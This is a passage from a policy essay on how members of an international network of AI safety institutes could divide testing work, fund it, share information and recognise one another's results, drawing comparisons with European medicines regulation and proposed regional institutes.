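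A coordinator could prevent such overlaps, but it would need to know what each member gives up by taking a task. Only the members know this, and an institute that dislikes a task can exaggerate what it would give up. A coordinator that runs an institute might also keep the most interesting work for that institute. And an institute forced to test for biological risks may do it badly, which is worse than having no tests if other members trust the results.

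The joint testing exercises were project groups in practice, and they show that such groups suit work with a clear end. They are less suited to upkeep, because someone has to retest each new model, repair the software and replace leaked questions long after the group has published its report. The standing groups that Adan and colleagues proposed could do this work if their members kept staff assigned to it.

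The three methods work better together than alone. Members could first say which subjects they want. The coordinator would then publish a list with one lead and one checker for each subject, so that everyone could see the gaps. A new subject would start as a trial project before any member took it on as a niche. A member that wanted to leave would give a year's notice and hand over its code, logs and private test questions. The coordinator would not need the power to give orders, although a government could still break its promise.

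### Where to put the coordinator

Somebody has to keep that list. *Safer together* compares three kinds of secretariat, and each would affect a division of labor differently.

A rotating secretariat, like the one in the G7, would keep any country from dominating the agenda for long and let each host bring its own specialty. But the next host could also change the priorities, so a member that had hired Swahili speakers for a five-year program might find after one year that nobody wanted the results anymore.

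A permanent secretariat in one country would keep better records and could plan further ahead. The Future Society gives the World Bank as an example. But the host country might favor the subjects it cares about, and other members might suspect this even when it was untrue.

An international organization such as the OECD or the UN would decide more neutrally who does what. It could collect contributions in proportion to GDP and reach countries without an institute. The Future Society warns that such an organization's procedures could be slow, that it might pay less attention to the most advanced models, and that companies would find it harder to share models with it. These problems are serious for testing but much less so for keeping a list of tasks. The organization could manage the list and the money, while the institutes exchanged sensitive results directly with each other.

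Britain's present role doesn't quite match any of the three. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced it without an end date, but UK AISI described Britain as coordinator "in 2026", so the post may rotate. Britain used the role to lead drafting of the best-practice document. It cannot assign work, and it has no separate Network staff who would stay if another country took over.

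An institute can also have influence without the title. NIST reported that the consensus at the San Diego meeting reflected many of the American institute's existing efforts, and the Network's document builds mainly on NIST's guidance for evaluators. American methods therefore shaped the common rules even though Britain led the drafting.

A permanent American seat in the secretariat, which Adan and colleagues considered likely under their plan, would have been fragile. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American institute's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. A secretariat with its own staff would depend less on events in one country.

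CSIS wanted each member's say to match what it contributes in time, money and expertise. This would reward members for taking on more work. But members would have to agree on how to weigh contributions such as hours of Swahili review against money, and those with the most money would probably have the most influence over that decision.

### Paying for the work nobody wants

Adan and colleagues suggested joint funding for a secretariat, working groups, and members that could not otherwise take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on factors such as GDP. Companies and charities could sponsor projects if the Network had strong transparency rules.

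Under a GDP formula, Kenya would owe little and the US would owe the largest share, although the US institute receives only $10 million a year. France's economy would count twice unless members made an exception, because France belongs to the Network both directly and through the EU.

Even a small fund could change which institute does which work. If the ten members contributed an average of £200,000 a year, the fund would have £2 million a year, about 3% of the British institute's budget. Suppose nobody wants to retest every new open-weight model for biological risks. Three qualified members offer to do it for £300,000, £400,000 and £600,000 a year. The fund gives the job to the lowest bidder but pays it £400,000, the next-lowest bid. A member's bid affects whether it gets the job but not how much it is paid, so it has little reason to exaggerate its costs.

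The coordinator could also use the bids to estimate roughly what each member gives up, which it needs to know to find the comparative advantage. But this works only if the bidders don't agree on their prices beforehand, and collusion is a real risk among ten institutes that know one another well. If the fund paid small members only for translation, it would also be paying them to remain auxiliaries, so part of the money should go to projects they lead.

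### What members would have to share

A member can stop doing a task only if it gets something useful from whoever takes over. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that those two institutes decide what to give the Network by asking whether the information could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, they should share it by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the Network, though perhaps not from a close ally. They should decide all other cases individually.

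The table sorts her examples and adds the kind of specialization that each group could support.

| Her advice | Information | What members could divide on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons from running an institute | Writing standards and building tools |
| Decide case by case | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of risk | Most testing by type of risk |
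| Withhold by default | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Pre-release testing on one another's behalf |

This is a problem for the strong form of specialization. A member that closed its biology team would need the British results before a model's release, but Thurnherr would withhold them at that stage. The member might receive them later, when the model was already on sale. Thurnherr wrote from the perspective of the institutes that have the information, so a member that relies on receiving it might set different limits on sharing.

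ISED, the department that houses the Canadian institute, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators tell the public enough to understand a result, share more with trusted bodies, and give developers the details they need to fix a weakness. The Canadian institute counts Network members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreak methods. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such detailed methods, because a leak could help attackers.

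The Canadian institute also thinks Network members are well suited to keeping test questions private, so that developers cannot train models on them. This could become a niche. Each member could write and guard questions on its own subject, run them on new models and report the scores. The others would have to trust questions they had never seen, so at least one other member should be able to inspect them.

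Members can also share too much. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same methods, and of strategies that become hard to correct once several institutes have adopted them. A checker could avoid this by designing its own test before reading the lead's. The two results would then be more independent, and independence strongly affects the share of dangers that both miss.

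Adan and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, as an example of how governments can exchange sensitive information through secure channels. They also suggest that the Network could one day have a clearing house for information.

Companies may tell a research institute less if a regulator will see its reports, and secure channels won't solve that. One possible rule is to tell the company before a test who will see the results. The EU's AI Office could use a partner's report as a reason to open its own inquiry, but would have to get the evidence for a penalty through its own legal powers. Findings of immediate danger would go to every government that needs to act. The company might still hold back, because an inquiry is unpleasant even without a fine. But it would know the terms, and the AI Office would not have to ignore a problem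 it had learned about.

### From a test plan to an accepted result

For a single model, mutual recognition could work like this:

1. **Plan:** The lead institute writes down what it will measure, on which version of the model and with which scoring rules. Members that want to rely on the test comment before it starts.
2. **Run:** The lead runs the test and keeps the full logs, along with the settings and the code.
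3. **Check:** Another member reads a sample of the logs and reruns some of the tasks if it has access to the model.
4. **Accept:** Each recipient accepts the measurement for that version and that purpose. It decides for itself whether the risk is tolerable.
5. **Reopen:** The acceptance ends when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or when someone finds a flaw in the test.

The fourth step leaves an important decision to each government. Two governments can agree that a model completed half of a simulated attack and still disagree about whether hospitals should use the model.

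NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's guidance document, covers much of the first two steps. It tells evaluators to score all models the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also warns that the same model can differ noticeably in ability depending on which company runs it. A recognized result would therefore have to name the provider as well as the model.

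The Network advises evaluators not to report results on the same questions they used to improve their prompts and, as a rule of thumb, to keep 20 to 30% of the questions for the final test. For a benchmark of 100 questions, this may leave only 25. A score of 80% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 points on all 100. The Network notes that the number of questions kept for the final test matters more than the percentage, so a recipient should ask how many questions a score is based on.

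In a similar example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. If one government set its limit at 80%, this test could not establish that the model was above it. Members would have to agree in the plan how to handle such results, such as by adding more questions.

The larger problem is that the document covers automated tests of models but excludes the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. A member that wanted to give up its own work on hacking or biological risks would need recognized methods for most of these. The AI Security Institute says members will next work on practices for agents.

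The document is also voluntary, and the Network wrote it for outside evaluators rather than for governments that want to accept one another's results. It has no procedure for accepting results or resolving disputes, so although members share part of a method, they don't yet have mutual recognition.

### How Europe shares the assessment of medicines

The EU has divided similar work among unequal national agencies since 1995. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug there submits one application to the European Medicines Agency, which relies on national experts for the scientific assessment. Every member state has a seat on the agency's committee for human medicines. The committee appoints two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur, and their national agencies lead the assessment.

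The rapporteur's team studies the company's data on the drug's quality, safety and effectiveness and sends the other countries a first report after about 80 days. The co-rapporteur's team used to write a complete second report. In more recent procedures it has often critiqued the first one instead, which takes less work and still has a second agency look for mistakes. The other members comment and the company answers their questions. The committee gives its opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to reply. The European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state.

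Since 2013, several agencies have been able to share the assessment of a drug by forming a multinational team, in which one might examine the manufacturing data and another the clinical trials. The rapporteur remains responsible for the whole report. A small agency with two good toxicologists can do important work this way without hiring experts in everything else.

The work is still spread very unevenly. Before Brexit, Britain's agencies were rapporteur or co-rapporteur for more than 370 medicines for people and animals. Each medicine has two lead agencies, so for all 28 member states to have led on that many, the EU would have needed about 5,180 centrally approved medicines (28 × 370 ÷ 2), and it had a fraction of that number. Even a system with common rules, shared funding and decades of practice relied heavily on a few strong agencies.

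Britain's departure also tested what happens when a strong member leaves. By April 2018, the European agency had reassigned all of these medicines to new lead assessors from the other 27 member states, Iceland and Norway. It helped that the agency knew exactly who was responsible for each medicine, had two years' notice of Britain's exit, and could draw on trained assessors in other countries. The Network could arrange clear responsibilities and notice periods by agreement, but having trained replacements would depend on members keeping a core capacity in subjects they leave to others.

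The Network cannot copy the legal requirements and fees that support the European system. A company must apply and hand over its data before it can sell a drug, and no member state can simply ignore the final decision. Companies also pay fees, part of which goes to the national agencies that do the work. An AI developer can refuse to let an institute test its model, and a small institute that tests a model for everybody receives no payment.

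*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the middle powers' joint statement of September 2026 called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Laws requiring such testing could oblige developers to cooperate and perhaps to pay. But the statement does not bind the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

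Medicines agencies mostly check trials that the company has run, while AI institutes often run the tests themselves, which takes more equipment and access. A drug's formula also stays largely the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model within weeks, so the Network would need a procedure faster than 210 days and would have to repeat it more often. It could still adopt the two named assessors, the written critique and the mixed teams without any new law.

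### Regional institutes

Several countries could also take on a niche together. *Safer together* presents the EU's membership as a model for regions whose countries don't each want an institute. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that it could be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join the Network.

The main benefit of a regional team is its size. Ten countries that can each afford three specialists could form one team of thirty, large enough to run models as well as review answers. The largest institutes would also find a regional team harder to overlook.

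Southeast Asia may be the first place outside Europe to test this. In 2025, the governments of ASEAN, the regional association, backed the creation of an ASEAN AI safety network. Of ASEAN's eleven members, only Singapore belongs to the international Network. If the ASEAN network also joined, it could take responsibility for tests in Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and other languages, which Singapore now organizes largely by inviting its neighbors to take part.

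But neighboring countries do not necessarily form a natural niche. Thai speakers cannot review answers in Vietnamese, so a regional body would have to divide the languages among its members. It would still have to settle who assigns the work, who does the dull parts and who pays. Singapore has by far the most experience and could come to hold the same position in the region that Britain holds in the Network. A regional team would be better suited to testing for risks that cross borders, such as online fraud, than to running tests that depend on one country's laws.

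A regional body would also need a clearly defined role alongside members from its region that already have their own seats. The EU now has two seats, its own and France's, and Germany may want a third. If the ASEAN body joined alongside Singapore, Southeast Asia would also have two. That seems fair for eleven countries, but as long as the Network decides by consensus, each additional member could also block decisions.
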